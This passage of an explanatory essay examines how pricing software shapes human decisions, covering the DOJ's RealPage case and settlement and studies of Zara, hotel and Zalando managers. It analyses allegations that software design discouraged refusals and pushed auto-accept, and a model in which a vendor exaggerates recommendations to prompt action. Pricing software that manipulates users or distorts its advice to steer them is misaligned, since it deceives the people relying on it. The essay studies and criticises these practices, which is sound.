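Pricing software can get users to accept more of its recommendations, without improving them, by making it slower or more awkward to refuse a price than to accept it. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage designed YieldStar and AIRM this way. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the federal government before trial, so this remains an allegation.

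### What a refusal costs

A property manager could accept the software's recommendations for several or all floor plans in one step. She had to refuse them one at a time, and for each refusal she had to write what RealPage called "specific business commentary". Keeping yesterday's rent counted as a refusal, so it took more work than changing the rent to the software's figure.

Suppose her building has twelve floor plans and each reason takes two minutes to write. Accepting every recommendation takes a few seconds, while refusing them all takes 24 minutes, and she has to finish before 9:30 a.m. She will rarely want to refuse all twelve, but the two minutes matter even for one. Writing a reason is clearly worth it if she thinks a rent is $100 too high, but it may not be if she thinks the rent is $5 too high. The rule therefore discourages small corrections most. That does little harm if her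 small disagreements are guesswork, but small rises add up when a new recommendation arrives every morning.

RealPage also told managers that their reason for refusing a price had to be something the model could not account for, such as construction nearby or renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price.

This rule suits a manager with private information. The one who entered $1,515 instead of $1,540 because of building work next door had the sort of reason RealPage asked for. The rule is poorly suited to catching errors. A manager may see a 9% rise in a slow month and conclude that the forecast is wrong, without knowing any fact that the software lacks. The rule also leaves little room for a landlord who wants to charge less than the building across the street, an ordinary reason for a low price in a competitive market.

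The Department describes no such requirement for acceptances. The written reasons would therefore show a landlord why managers refused prices, but not why they accepted them or whether they had read them first. Romeo and Conti found that effort spent on checking reduces automation bias, but RealPage's rule required effort only from managers who had already decided to disagree, so a manager could approve every price unread. One client complained that RealPage was using the design to try to persuade users to take the recommendations, almost as if it had made it "hard to do anything but".

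### Pricing advisors and the manager's boss

Refusing a price also brought other people into the decision. The property manager knew that a pricing advisor would see her reason and, if unconvinced, take it to her boss. In a training session for clients, a manager of RealPage's advisors said that if a property manager wanted to cut a rent when the software recommended raising it, the advisor would "stop the process" and talk to her superiors.

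Yesterday's rent for the floor plan was $1,500, and the software recommends $1,540. If the manager sets it at $1,515, she is still raising the rent, though by less than recommended, and an advisor who accepts her reason can approve it. If she sets it at $1,480, she is cutting the rent, and her boss will probably hear about it that morning. If she accepts $1,540 and it is too high, her boss may not notice until apartments have been empty for weeks. A manager who isn't sure which rent is right therefore has good reason to accept the recommendation, since nobody will question it that day.

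The advisors also make it less clear that competing landlords decide separately. The Department alleges that in at least 683 zip codes, a RealPage advisor was responsible for buildings run by different landlords, and that RealPage took no steps to keep one advisor from handling competing buildings. The same advisor could therefore question rent cuts at two buildings competing for the same tenants.

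Landlords could use their own revenue managers instead, but RealPage first required those employees to pass a certification course. Over several days, trainees observed and led pricing calls with property managers, then took a written exam. Employees of different landlords sometimes took the course together. The Department argues that the training taught in-house staff at different companies to use the software in the same way. The weakness of this training is that RealPage wrote the course and the exam for people whose job was partly to check RealPage's recommendations. Training is not suspicious in itself, since a reviewer who knows a program well should be better at spotting its mistakes.

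### Auto-accept

Landlords could change the limits on auto-accept, 3% a day and 8% a week by default, or switch the feature off.

At the default limits, a $2,000 rent could go to $2,060 on Monday, about $2,122 on Tuesday and $2,160 on Wednesday, when it would reach the weekly limit. If it rose by the full 8% every week, then after four weeks it would be:

$2,000 × 1.08⁴ ≈ $2,721

That is a hypothetical rise of 36%, based on what the settings permit. The software would have had to recommend the largest allowed rise four weeks in a row, and a manager could have stepped in at any point. If the same limits apply to cuts, four weeks of the largest cuts would lower the rent to about $1,433.

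Daily and weekly limits control how fast a rent moves but not how far. A jump from $2,000 to $2,721 in one day would go to a person because it is far above 3%, but the same increase spread over four weeks would not. To limit the total change, a landlord could add a limit measured from the last rent that a person had reviewed. If that limit were 10%, a person would have to review the rent before it passed $2,200, which would happen in the second week at the fastest permitted pace.

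Ordinary auto-accept leaves changes that are too large for a person to review. Partial auto-accept applies as much of the change as the limits allow. Under a 4% daily limit, if the software recommends raising the rent on a $2,000 apartment by 5%, to $2,100, the rent goes to $2,080 on the first day. If the recommendation is still $2,100 the next day, the remaining rise of just under 1% also goes through, and the full increase takes effect without anyone having to review it.

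This matters most when the software is wrong. Suppose bad data leads it to recommend $2,400 for the same apartment, a rise of 20%. Ordinary auto-accept would hold a jump of that size for review. Partial auto-accept would instead raise the rent in smaller steps that look ordinary. With the default limits, the rent could be $2,160 by the end of the first week, about $2,333 by the end of the second, and $2,400 on the first day of the third, unless the software or a person corrected the error first.

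RealPage wanted landlords to use auto-accept more over time, according to the Department. Its internal guidance was to confirm that the feature was on when setting up new clients. Its training material described introducing auto-accept, building trust, and eventually having clients let it run with very wide limits, which RealPage described as "accept all recommendations". RealPage taught advisors to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted wider limits.

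RealPage trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept turn it on with limits of 0%. At 0% it never accepts a price change, but the landlord has now agreed to use the feature, and the advisor only has to argue for a higher limit. Going from 0% to 3% looks like a small adjustment, but it means price changes start to go through without anyone reviewing them. RealPage also advised its staff to ask whether a client who wasn't ready for auto-accept was ready for revenue management at all.

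A landlord who has checked a year of recommendations and found few bad ones might reasonably widen the limits and review fewer of them. But in the passages that the Department quotes, the condition for wider limits is the client's trust, and clients can come to trust software without checking it. A client who has stopped reviewing prices also has fewer chances to find out that the trust was misplaced.

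How much the 3% and 8% limits mattered depends on how many landlords left them in place. The Department alleges only that "a significant number" of landlords effectively handed their pricing to RealPage through auto-accept or other settings. At the fashion retailer Zalando, where the algorithm's price applies by default, people overrode about 7% of daily prices, far less than the share of rents that fell outside RealPage's 1% band. That fits the idea that people tend to leave defaults alone, but the two figures count different things, and Zalando's staff may have too many products to override more prices.

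### Reasons to make refusal harder

The vendor argues that managers price emotionally and that making refusal slightly harder makes them more consistent. In a passage the Department quotes, RealPage said its software helps curb landlords' instincts in a weak market either to slash rents or to hold them while the building loses tenants. The plaintiffs italicized only the words about slashing rents. But a manager who stubbornly refuses to cut a rent also needs correcting, and tenants would benefit if the software corrected her. Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that landlords with pricing software charged less than others during the 2008–2010 recession is consistent with this. The rest of the passage is harder to reconcile with a neutral aim of consistency, because RealPage went on to promise "every possible opportunity to increase price" even in the worst conditions.

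One client also endorsed the advisors' role, saying it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. This is plausible, because a manager who has had three apartments empty for two weeks may want to cut every rent in the building, and an advisor who isn't under the same pressure can ask whether the forecast supports it.

The experiments by Dietvorst, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and their colleagues partly support the vendor, since people often rejected a better model or changed its prices for the worse. If property managers' changes are like these, discouraging them would improve prices on average. But people also followed the apartment-price model too closely when an apartment had an unusual number of bathrooms, which is the kind of case a reviewer should catch. Making every refusal harder discourages good refusals as well as bad ones. It would be better to ask managers for a reason when the stakes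 are high, such as when they accept or refuse a change of more than 5%.

A landlord may also want to make it slightly harder for its own employees to refuse a recommended price. The owner of fifty buildings can't ask every manager why she changed a rent, and requiring a written reason helps the owner tell whether she was responding to construction at the building or was just nervous about the price. The Department is concerned about a vendor that applies the same requirement to landlords who are supposed to compete, not about an owner who uses it to manage its own staff.

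RealPage's main public evidence that landlords remained free to choose is that they accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. This shows that the software's design did not stop managers from refusing, but not how many more recommendations they would have refused if refusing had been as easy as accepting.

### The settlement with the federal government

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment*, filed on 24 November 2025, would change several of these features. It contains no admission by RealPage, and the parties agreed to it without a trial.

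| Feature | As the Department alleged | Proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a price | One at a time, with a written reason | RealPage's products may not prohibit, discourage or impede refusals |
| Auto-accept | Default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Users must set the limits individually |
| Price range based on competitors | Recommendations could go above the top but not below the bottom | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below as above |
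| Encouraging acceptance | RealPage trained advisors to seek wider auto-accept limits | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or reward its staff for getting it |

In *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), the Department of Justice responded to eight public comments and stood by the settlement's terms. On 1 May 2026, Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the Department had told the court the deal fully resolved the matter. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by 19 May, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, and the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as entered in a July filing. Under the proposed terms, the judgment lasts seven years from entry, though the Department can end it after four.

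The approval did not end the states' cases. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina's attorney general was still pursuing the state's claims. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

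The government accepted that RealPage could keep selling the software within these terms, but the proposed judgment includes no finding on whether the old design was lawful. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said that the company denied any wrongdoing and that the Justice Department had shown a "willingness to bless the legality" of RealPage's past and planned product changes, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

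### How far the terms reach

The rule on refusals applies to RealPage, but landlords may still use its software to record their decisions to reject or override prices. A landlord could therefore keep requiring its managers to write a reason for each refusal. Those managers might notice little change, although the requirement would now be their employer's choice.

Under the proposed judgment, any auto-accept feature must *require* users to set their own limits, which would eliminate default limits. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), its official explanation of the settlement, describes the rule that way in one place, but elsewhere describes it as requiring only that users be able to configure the feature. That weaker rule would change almost nothing, because landlords could already adjust the limits. The text of the judgment supports the stricter version. However,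 advisors may still discuss settings with clients, and an advisor who mentions 3% and 8% to a landlord who has no default to start from has supplied an anchor.

The symmetry rule covers only what the judgment calls the governor guardrail, a limit on how much a floor plan's recommendation can change from the previous day's. The user must choose the percentage, and it must be the same for rises and falls. Auto-accept does not have to be symmetric, so a landlord could set it to take rises of up to 3% and no cuts. If the software then recommended $2,040, $2,000, $2,050 and $1,990 on four successive days for a $2,000 apartment, the rent would rise to $2,050 and stay there until someone approved a cut.

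Pricing advisors may still talk to individual clients about rents and settings, but only using public information or that client's own data. They may not pass on other landlords' confidential information, which the judgment defines to include the software settings that landlords had allegedly exchanged. RealPage can't pay its staff for getting prices accepted, but an advisor can still argue for a price. The terms don't mention whether an advisor may take a dispute to the manager's boss. That probably depends on how the court reads the ban on impeding refusals "in any way".

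The Department of Justice chooses a monitor, subject to the court's approval, to check that RealPage complies. The monitor serves for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months, and can inspect RealPage's code, interview its staff and report to the Department every year. RealPage's own compliance officer must also audit the rules on auto-accept, refusals and price ranges. The monitor can readily check whether a button exists or a default has been removed, but will find it harder to tell from code whether an advisor's phone call has made a manager reluctant to refuse a price. The monitor's reports will be mostly confidential, so the public may not learn whether managers refuse more often than before.

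### Can easy refusal keep rents independent?

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, accepted the aims of the settlement but doubted that it would achieve them. Its main objection to the rules on software features was that a recommendation can raise rents even when landlords reject it. In its example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% rise to every client in an area. Each landlord expects that its competitors received similar advice and so feels safe raising rents by 10%.

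If the software recommends $2,400 for an apartment that rents for $2,000 and the landlord charges $2,200, the final rent is about 8% below the recommendation. That counts as a refusal even if any rent within 5% of the recommendation counts as acceptance. If every landlord did the same, the acceptance rate would be zero, but rents would still rise 10%. For a landlord who would otherwise have kept the rent at $2,000, the recommendation has a weight of 0.5, because the rent moved halfway towards it. The settlement makes this kind of refusal easier but does not address the $200 increase.

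The example shows that someone can refuse a recommendation freely without necessarily deciding independently. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a landlord who raised the rent by only 5% would attract tenants from the others, so each would be tempted to undercut. In Normann and colleagues' laboratory experiment, sellers often undercut a high recommended price, and prices fell. Landlords would also notice if a 10% rise left apartments empty. The danger is greater where a few landlords manage most of an area's apartments and can watch each other's rents.

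The Institute also objected to the rules on data. It said that a landlord could collect competitors' confidential figures and enter them into the software, and that RealPage could then use them to produce that landlord's recommendations. The proposed text does not appear to prohibit this. The Institute also said RealPage could train its models on these figures, but it seems to have misread the text, which forbids this. It found the definition of competitors' data ambiguous enough that RealPage might claim a right to keep using all its clients' current data, though it thought the stricter reading was more likely.

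Finally, the Institute asked for a monitor with the right expertise and for the Department to keep tracking rents and reopen the case if they stayed above competitive levels. Tracking rents would help, but it would not show the effect of easier refusals, because the proposed judgment gave RealPage the same 180 days to stop using competitors' confidential data in its recommendations and to remove obstacles to rejecting them. If managers now accept fewer prices, it may be because refusing is easier or because they think the recommendations have become worse. RealPage could have separated the two explanations by first dropping the requirement for written reasons at randomly selected buildings while leaving the recommendations unchanged.

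## Why do employees follow or reject recommended prices?

An employee who receives a recommended price has her own interests to consider as well as the firm's. Approving a bad recommended rent and overriding a good one may cost a landlord the same amount, but the manager who approved the bad one can say that she followed the system. Habit and workload also matter. Two field studies give detailed evidence on them, one of clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara and one of nine European hotels.

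### Who takes the blame for a bad price

Suppose a property manager can either follow a recommendation or replace it with her own price, and one of the two prices is right. She then faces four possible outcomes:

| | The recommendation was good | The recommendation was bad |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | The rent works, and she gets little credit | The rent fails, and she can share the blame with the software |
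| She overrode it | The rent fails, and she takes the blame alone | The rent works, and she gets credit if anyone notices |

Suppose that overriding a good recommendation or following a bad one would cost the landlord $1,000. The manager would lose $100 of her bonus for overriding a good recommendation, but only $20 for following a bad one, because her boss would partly blame the software. Building work is about to start next door, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the recommended rent is wrong.

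| Her choice | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost to the landlord | Expected cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 70% | $700 | $14 |
| Override | 30% | $300 | $30 |

Following the recommendation saves her $16 on average and costs the landlord an extra $400. If q is the chance that the recommendation is bad, she will override it only when:

q × $20 > (1 − q) × $100

She therefore overrides only when she is more than about 83% sure that the software is wrong, whereas the landlord would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure. If she is 60% or 70% sure, she follows the recommendation, and the price doesn't reflect her private information.

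The landlord could solve this by treating both mistakes alike. It could also pay $50 for each good override, which would lower the employee's threshold for overriding from 83% to about 59%. But the landlord would need to know which overrides were good, and nobody observes what would have happened at the rent she rejected.

A manager can also be blamed more for accepting a bad recommendation than for overriding a good one, because some bosses may think that a manager who approves everything isn't doing her job. If the $20 and the $100 were swapped, she would override any recommendation that she thought had more than a 17% chance of being bad, and she would replace many good prices with worse ones.

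The table's argument about incentives fits some firms better than others. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, a draft of the hotel study, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022) suggest that responsibility for mistakes typically rests with whoever makes the final decision, while the software's designer largely escapes liability. They think this is a significant reason why vendors sell recommendations instead of automatic pricing, since a client can't easily tell bad pricing advice from bad management. If a manager's boss also holds the final decision-maker responsible, following the software will give the manager little protection. Accepting a recommendation may still be safer for her where disputed refusals go straight to her boss, as they allegedly did at RealPage's clients.

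An employee's boss will notice some pricing mistakes more than others. An apartment that stands empty for a month shows up in the occupancy figures, but one rented for $40 too little looks like a success. A firm can therefore change which prices its employees are willing to approve by changing the figures it tracks.

### What RealPage's clients agreed to reward

The Department of Justice alleges that landlords who used RealPage's pricing advisors agreed to change some of these figures. They agreed to judge the software officially by revenue growth and not by occupancy, and to change the commissions of leasing agents, who show apartments and sign up tenants, to "motivate sales behavior that is consistent with the objectives of revenue growth".

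Suppose a building has 20 apartments. At $1,500 a month, all of them rent, which brings in $30,000. At $1,600, one stays empty, and the other 19 bring in $30,400. The higher rent increases revenue but lowers occupancy.

| | Rent of $1,500 | Rent of $1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $30,000 | $30,400 |
| Occupancy | 100% | 95% |
| Commission at $100 per lease | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| Commission at 6% of the first month's rent | $1,800 | $1,824 |

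A leasing agent who earns a flat $100 per lease would prefer the lower rent and has a reason to press the property manager for it, while an agent who earns a percentage slightly prefers the higher one. A manager who wanted to refuse a rise would therefore probably get less support from agents paid a percentage. The complaint doesn't give the commission formulas that landlords adopted, and the terms it describes cover leasing agents, not the property managers who review the recommendations. The clients also agreed to quote prospective tenants only prices from the software, which left agents less room to offer a lower rent.

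Owners have reason to prefer revenue to occupancy as a measure, because a landlord can fill any building by charging too little, and staff who are paid for full buildings may do that. But revenue growth is a weak test of the software, because rents also rise with the market. Owners who drop occupancy as a measure also give less weight to the earliest sign that a rent is too high. Calder-Wang and Kim found that during the recovery of the 2010s, the software's users had higher rents but more empty apartments, so whether it looked like a success then could depend on the measure.

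Neither term guarantees that employees will act differently. Zara already paid its managers according to revenue, and they still rejected many recommendations designed to increase it.

### Zara's managers and unsold stock

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven of Zara's end-of-season clearance sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. Each sale lasted about 10–12 weeks, and every week the manager responsible for a country decided how far to mark down each category of clothes (products of one type that shared a price). The data cover 20 groups of women's clothing and 374,366 pricing decisions, in 56 countries at the start and 84 by the end.

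Before the software arrived, managers relied on a weekly report that listed the stock left in each category and estimated when it would run out at the current rate of sales. If that date fell after the end of the sale, the manager usually cut the price. Managers usually aimed to sell at least 90% of their starting stock.

Clearing stock and maximising revenue are different goals. Selling 100 coats at €30 brings in €3,000. If only 80 would sell at €40, the higher price still brings in more, €3,200, but leaves 20 coats unsold. The new software forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, which sometimes meant leaving stock unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

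Zara let managers override the software because it considered human oversight important. Since their pay rose with revenue and the pilot had gone well, the company expected them to follow most recommendations anyway. In the winter 2010 sale, they did so less often than it had hoped:

| Manager's price | Countries where Zara owned the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
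| Lower than recommended | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher than recommended | 16.4% | 15.1% |

These rates count only exact matches, which is a stricter standard than RealPage's 1% rule. In franchise countries, a separate company ran the stores, and its managers could ignore the software. In the other countries, managers had to use it but could change any price.

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended holding. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9%. Departures also rose with the old run-out figure, the number of weeks it would take to sell a category. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week raised the chance of a departure by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 39%, and the average gap between the manager's price and the recommendation by 1.25 points, from 11.6%. The results for franchises were similar.

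Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think stock was more noticeable than revenue. A manager can count unsold coats, but she can't see the revenue that a higher price would have brought in. The software's designers had also modelled its screen on the old reports, so it still highlighted stock and speed of sales.

Managers' old routine also included merging price categories, which saved work. Under Zara's rules, once two categories had the same price, they had to stay together for the rest of the sale. A manager who marked €19.95 tops down to match the €14.95 ones therefore had one fewer decision to make every week. The pilot had shown that merging categories this quickly lost revenue. But managers had hundreds of prices to set each week, and when they departed from the recommendations, they typically ended up with one fewer category than the software had proposed.

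Having more categories to price also made managers in countries where Zara runs its own stores more likely to depart from the software's recommended prices. Each additional category in a group raised the chance by 2.6 percentage points and the average gap between the managers' prices and the recommended ones by about the same amount. Franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to depart with each additional category, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

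A heavier workload led some managers to return to their old method and others to rely on the software. The managers for countries where Zara runs its own stores all worked at its headquarters in Spain, where colleagues could compare them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers may have felt a need to prove their worth when the work got harder, whereas franchise managers, who worked separately, could delegate more comfortably. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the case in the blame table where approving every recommendation looks bad.

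### What changed when managers could see revenue

Zara then changed the software's screen twice. In summer 2011 it began showing a revenue score, the money a sale had brought in as a percentage of what the starting stock would have brought in at regular prices. Stock worth €2,000 at regular prices that had brought in €900 scored 45. In summer 2012 Zara added the same manager's score for the same group and week of the previous year, so a manager at 45 could see, for example, that she had been at 48 a year earlier.

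Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore compared how managers' behavior changed in franchise countries and in countries where Zara owned the stores. Unlike franchise managers, those in countries with Zara-owned stores had helped design the new screen.

The score alone had no significant effect on how often franchises followed the software. Adding last year's score raised adherence by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other countries. This difference is evidence that the changes did more than remind managers that the software existed, since the first change should have done that too. Without a comparison, managers probably learned little from the score about whether their prices were any good.

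The effect was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the bottom quarter and fell by 4.7 in the top quarter. Some of this narrowing could be chance, because people with unusually low adherence in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next. But chance would not explain the rise in the franchises' average adherence.

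The 9.5-point estimate is imperfect because managers in countries where Zara runs its own stores also saw the new screen. If it made them follow the software more, the true effect was larger. Other things that affected only franchises in 2012 could also have raised or lowered the estimate. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call the results on the two changes preliminary and say they can't prove from their data which bias led managers to depart from the recommendations. Average adherence stayed below 70% even after both changes.

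Throughout the study, both managers and software were supposed to increase revenue, and the pay scheme stayed the same when the screen changed. Zara is therefore a useful warning about the RealPage terms, because a firm can pay employees for one result while the figures they see every week draw their attention to another.

### Hotel managers who leave prices alone

The hotel managers, by contrast, had trouble finding time to change prices at all. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in the accepted version of *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels over about 14 months. The hotels were family-run and had around 50 rooms each, so pricing was a small part of the manager's week. An outside company recommended a price for every room type and arrival date. It charged a fixed fee, but it still had an incentive to raise the hotels' revenue because it advertised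 its clients' gains to win new business.

The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, while the actual price changed about once every 35 days. The manager had a below 1% chance of changing the price on a given day if the recommendation had stayed the same since her last price change, and an above 11% chance if it had moved by more than 10%.

Across all the data, about two-thirds of managers' price changes matched the software's recommendation exactly. When the old price had also matched the software's, the share was about 84%, and it was 95% after recommended changes of more than 10%.

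Copying the recommended price took one click, whereas entering a different one meant typing it on another screen. The timing of price changes also suggests that managers fitted pricing around other work. The 2022 draft by Garcia and colleagues shows that one hotel made 47% of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, though demand for rooms on future dates is unlikely to shift mainly on Tuesdays. A summary from the University of Salzburg, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, attributes the difficulty to the large number of recommendations.

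### Why an adviser might exaggerate

The vendor and the manager both want a profitable price, but only the manager has to do the work of changing it. Garcia and colleagues argue that this gives the vendor a reason to distort its recommendations. In their model, each price is a percentage change since the manager's last update, and the best change is:

p* = x + y + z

Here x is the information the software has, y is what the manager learns by giving the room some attention, and z is what she learns only by thinking hard about it. The hotel's loss from charging p instead of the best price p* is proportional to (p − p*)², so missing the best price by 10% costs four times as much as missing it by 5%.

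The manager sees the recommendation and can then do one of three things:

1. She can leave the old price in place, which takes no effort.
2. She can give the room some attention and learn y, perhaps that the chef is on leave, and then copy the recommendation.
3. She can spend further effort to learn z and type in her own price.

An employee makes the effort to change a price only if she expects the better price to be worth it. A larger recommended change suggests that the current price is further from the right one, so she is more likely to act. The algorithm's vendor wants her to act more often than she finds worthwhile, and it can encourage this by exaggerating the recommended change.

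Suppose a room costs €100 and the software's data suggest a price of €110. With a bias factor of 1.2, the vendor exaggerates the 10% rise to 12% and recommends €112. An experienced manager knows this and infers that the data suggest €110. She may copy €112 anyway, because correcting the €2 difference isn't worth the effort of typing in €110. If €110 is the right price, copying €112 is still much better than leaving the price at €100, because the squared error is 4 instead of 100.

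The vendor keeps exaggerating even though managers see through it, because if it switched to recommending €110, a manager who still expected exaggeration would take the true figure to be about €108 and be less likely to act on it. But managers copy most of the vendor's recommendations exactly, so exaggerating too much would lead to worse prices. In the model's equilibrium, these two effects balance, and the vendor would gain nothing by exaggerating slightly more or less.

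The model also explains why managers copy large changes more often than small ones. A manager attends to a small change only when she has time to spare, and she may then work out her own price. She attends to a large change even on a busy day, when she only has time to copy it.

### How large the distortion was

When hotel managers typed in their own prices, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a change of only about 0.72% in the price they set. This is partly because managers correct for exaggeration in the recommendations. Setting their own price also takes effort, so they do it mostly when they know something that contradicts the software, which lowers their average response further. After allowing for this second effect, Garcia and colleagues estimate a bias factor of 1.2 for the hotels together and between 1.05 and 1.5 for individual hotels. Without that allowance, the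 factor would be 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.39.

The researchers had no access to the vendor's algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers behaved. This inference is the weakest point of the argument, because managers who disliked moving far from the old price would also adopt only part of a recommended change, even if it were not exaggerated. The 2022 draft does rule out one simpler explanation, that the vendor wanted low prices to fill rooms, because the recommendations overstated rises and cuts by about the same amount.

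In the draft's estimates for all hotels combined, information that only managers could obtain accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the best price, and the software's information accounts for about a third. But managers rarely used the information available only to them, because the extra effort of working out a price was roughly ten times the effort of considering the recommendation.

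With employees deciding whether to follow the recommendations, the expected loss from mispricing was only 1–2% lower than if prices had never changed. Garcia and colleagues estimate that letting the software set every price would have made it 4–36% lower, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often, 10% from the vendor no longer needing to exaggerate its recommendations, and 10% from processing information without effort.

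These results come from simulations, since no hotel in the study handed over its pricing to the software, and a 36% smaller loss from mispricing doesn't mean 36% more revenue. The study also included only hotels that had long experience with the software and no neighbour using the same vendor. The simulations make it plausible that the managers' involvement did harm mainly through delay. Most of the time, managers left a recommendation unused because they hadn't got to it, not because they had considered and rejected it.

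### Telling judgement from habit

An employee's departure from a recommended price reflects judgement when she acts on private information. Pricing records seldom include that information, but they do include other factors that can predict her departures, such as stock levels, the number of prices she had to set and the day of the week.

Zara's managers departed from the recommended prices more often when stock was selling slowly. The software already had the stock and sales figures, so managers who reacted to them were applying an older rule to the same data rather than adding private information. Habit is therefore the best explanation for many of the extra markdowns. The merged categories and the hotels' decisions on busy Tuesdays suggest workload instead.

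A heavy workload can lead employees to follow or reject recommended prices, depending on which takes less work. Busy hotel managers left old prices in place because doing so took no effort. At Zara, some busy managers overrode the software because merging two categories saved work in later weeks. A busy property manager using RealPage's software could accept a whole list of recommended prices at once.

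Habit and workload leave much of the Zara managers' behavior unexplained. Even ten extra weeks of stock would raise the chance that a manager departs from the recommended price by only about nine percentage points. Managers also set prices above the recommendation in about one decision in six, which a desire to clear stock can't explain. Some of those higher prices may have come from merging categories and others from knowledge of local demand, but the study doesn't separate the two causes.

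The prices that hotel managers typed in themselves are more likely to reflect judgement, because setting them took effort. A manager who cuts her price after hearing that a festival has been cancelled is adding information, but one who turns a recommended 12% rise into 10% because she knows the software exaggerates is only undoing a distortion. The software seldom adopted either kind of correction. According to the 2022 draft, it usually changed its recommendation right after a manager set her own price, but only 13% of those new recommendations matched hers.

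Some landlords also had reasons that sound like real judgement. The Department of Justice describes a meeting of RealPage's clients in May 2021, when rents were recovering from the pandemic. One participant said the software had been too slow to respond at about a third of the communities they managed, so they were charging more than it recommended. The department's complaint also alleges that a property manager at the landlord Cortland phoned two competitors for their rents before deciding what to do about a recommendation. This information didn't make her decision more independent, because it came from competitors, although a firm might call it good judgement to look for facts beyond the recommendation.

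Incentives are the hardest cause to find in the records, because the kind of blame in the first table leads managers to accept rents they doubt. The manager who is 70% sure that a rent is wrong and approves it anyway leaves the same record as one who agrees with it. To find such cases, a landlord would have to review accepted rents as well as overrides, starting with buildings where the manager had an obvious reason to object, such as construction next door.

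## Do human overrides lead to better prices?

Some overrides lead to prices that earn the firm more profit, and others lead to prices that earn it less. The most direct test comes from Zalando. Ordinary pricing records can't show whether an override helped, so Huelden and colleagues blocked overrides there at random and measured the effect. In their larger experiment, blocking overrides reduced profit on products whose overrides had looked promising in advance, but not on products whose overrides had looked poor.

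### Why pricing records mislead

People don't choose at random which prices to override, so comparing the earnings of overridden products with those of the rest doesn't show whether the overrides helped. Suppose a manager cuts the prices of only the boots that are selling badly. Those styles then earn €200 a week on average, and the others earn €500. If the slow styles would have earned only €150 at the software's price, her cuts added €50 per style, even though those styles still earned €300 less than the others. If she had picked the bestsellers, the same comparison would have made her overrides look better than they were.

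Comparing sales of the same boots before and after the price cut doesn't solve the problem. When a manager cuts the price after an unusually bad week, sales often recover, but they would probably have recovered somewhat without the cut.

*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, by Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, shows how large the error can be. It analysed more than two million approvals from an American lender that offered car loans through dealers. The lender set an interest rate for each applicant, and the dealer could negotiate a different one within limits. At first sight, borrowers seemed to respond little to the rate. Among the safest borrowers, a 1% rise in the rate (from 6% to 6.06%, say) was associated with only a 0.38% fall in the chance of taking the loan.

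But dealers quoted higher rates to people who seemed willing to pay them, so high rates and accepted loans tended to go together. To correct for this, Phillips and colleagues predicted the rate each borrower would have got without negotiation, using the features of the loan and the average rate for similar loans in other regions that month. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted rates as the dealer's adjustment. This correction nearly tripled the estimated response, from 0.38% to 1.10%. The most profitable rates averaged about 30% when calculated from the uncorrected estimates, compared with under 8% after the correction. The same method found no significant bias at an online lender that set all its rates centrally.

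A firm can measure the effect of overrides by letting managers propose them as usual and then blocking some at random. Every product in the comparison is then one that a manager wanted to reprice, and the two groups differ systematically only in whether the manager's price took effect. If the blocked products earn €150 on average and the others €200, the overrides added about €50 each. The test covers only the overrides that managers propose, so it doesn't count against them any absurd prices from the software that they fail to notice.

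### How Zalando's managers change prices

Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. It then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that is predicted to earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails limit the size of the discount and how far a price can move in a week, because forecasts are less reliable for prices far from past ones.

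Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the resulting prices and may lower them but not raise them. They pick products where they think they can improve on the software. They always propose the same discount in every country, although the software sets a separate price for each. If a coat sells quickly in Sweden and slowly in Italy, a 40% discount may be right for Italy but give away profit on every coat sold in Sweden. Setting separate discounts would be much more work because managers cover so many products and countries.

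Pricing managers then review the proposals for each country, approving or rejecting them in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounting fits the country's business constraints. Two people therefore approve each override, but only the category manager considers the individual product's price.

In the period Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Managers may have been discounting stock that would have earned little at any price, so the lower share of profit doesn't show that the overrides were bad decisions.

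### Blocking the least promising overrides

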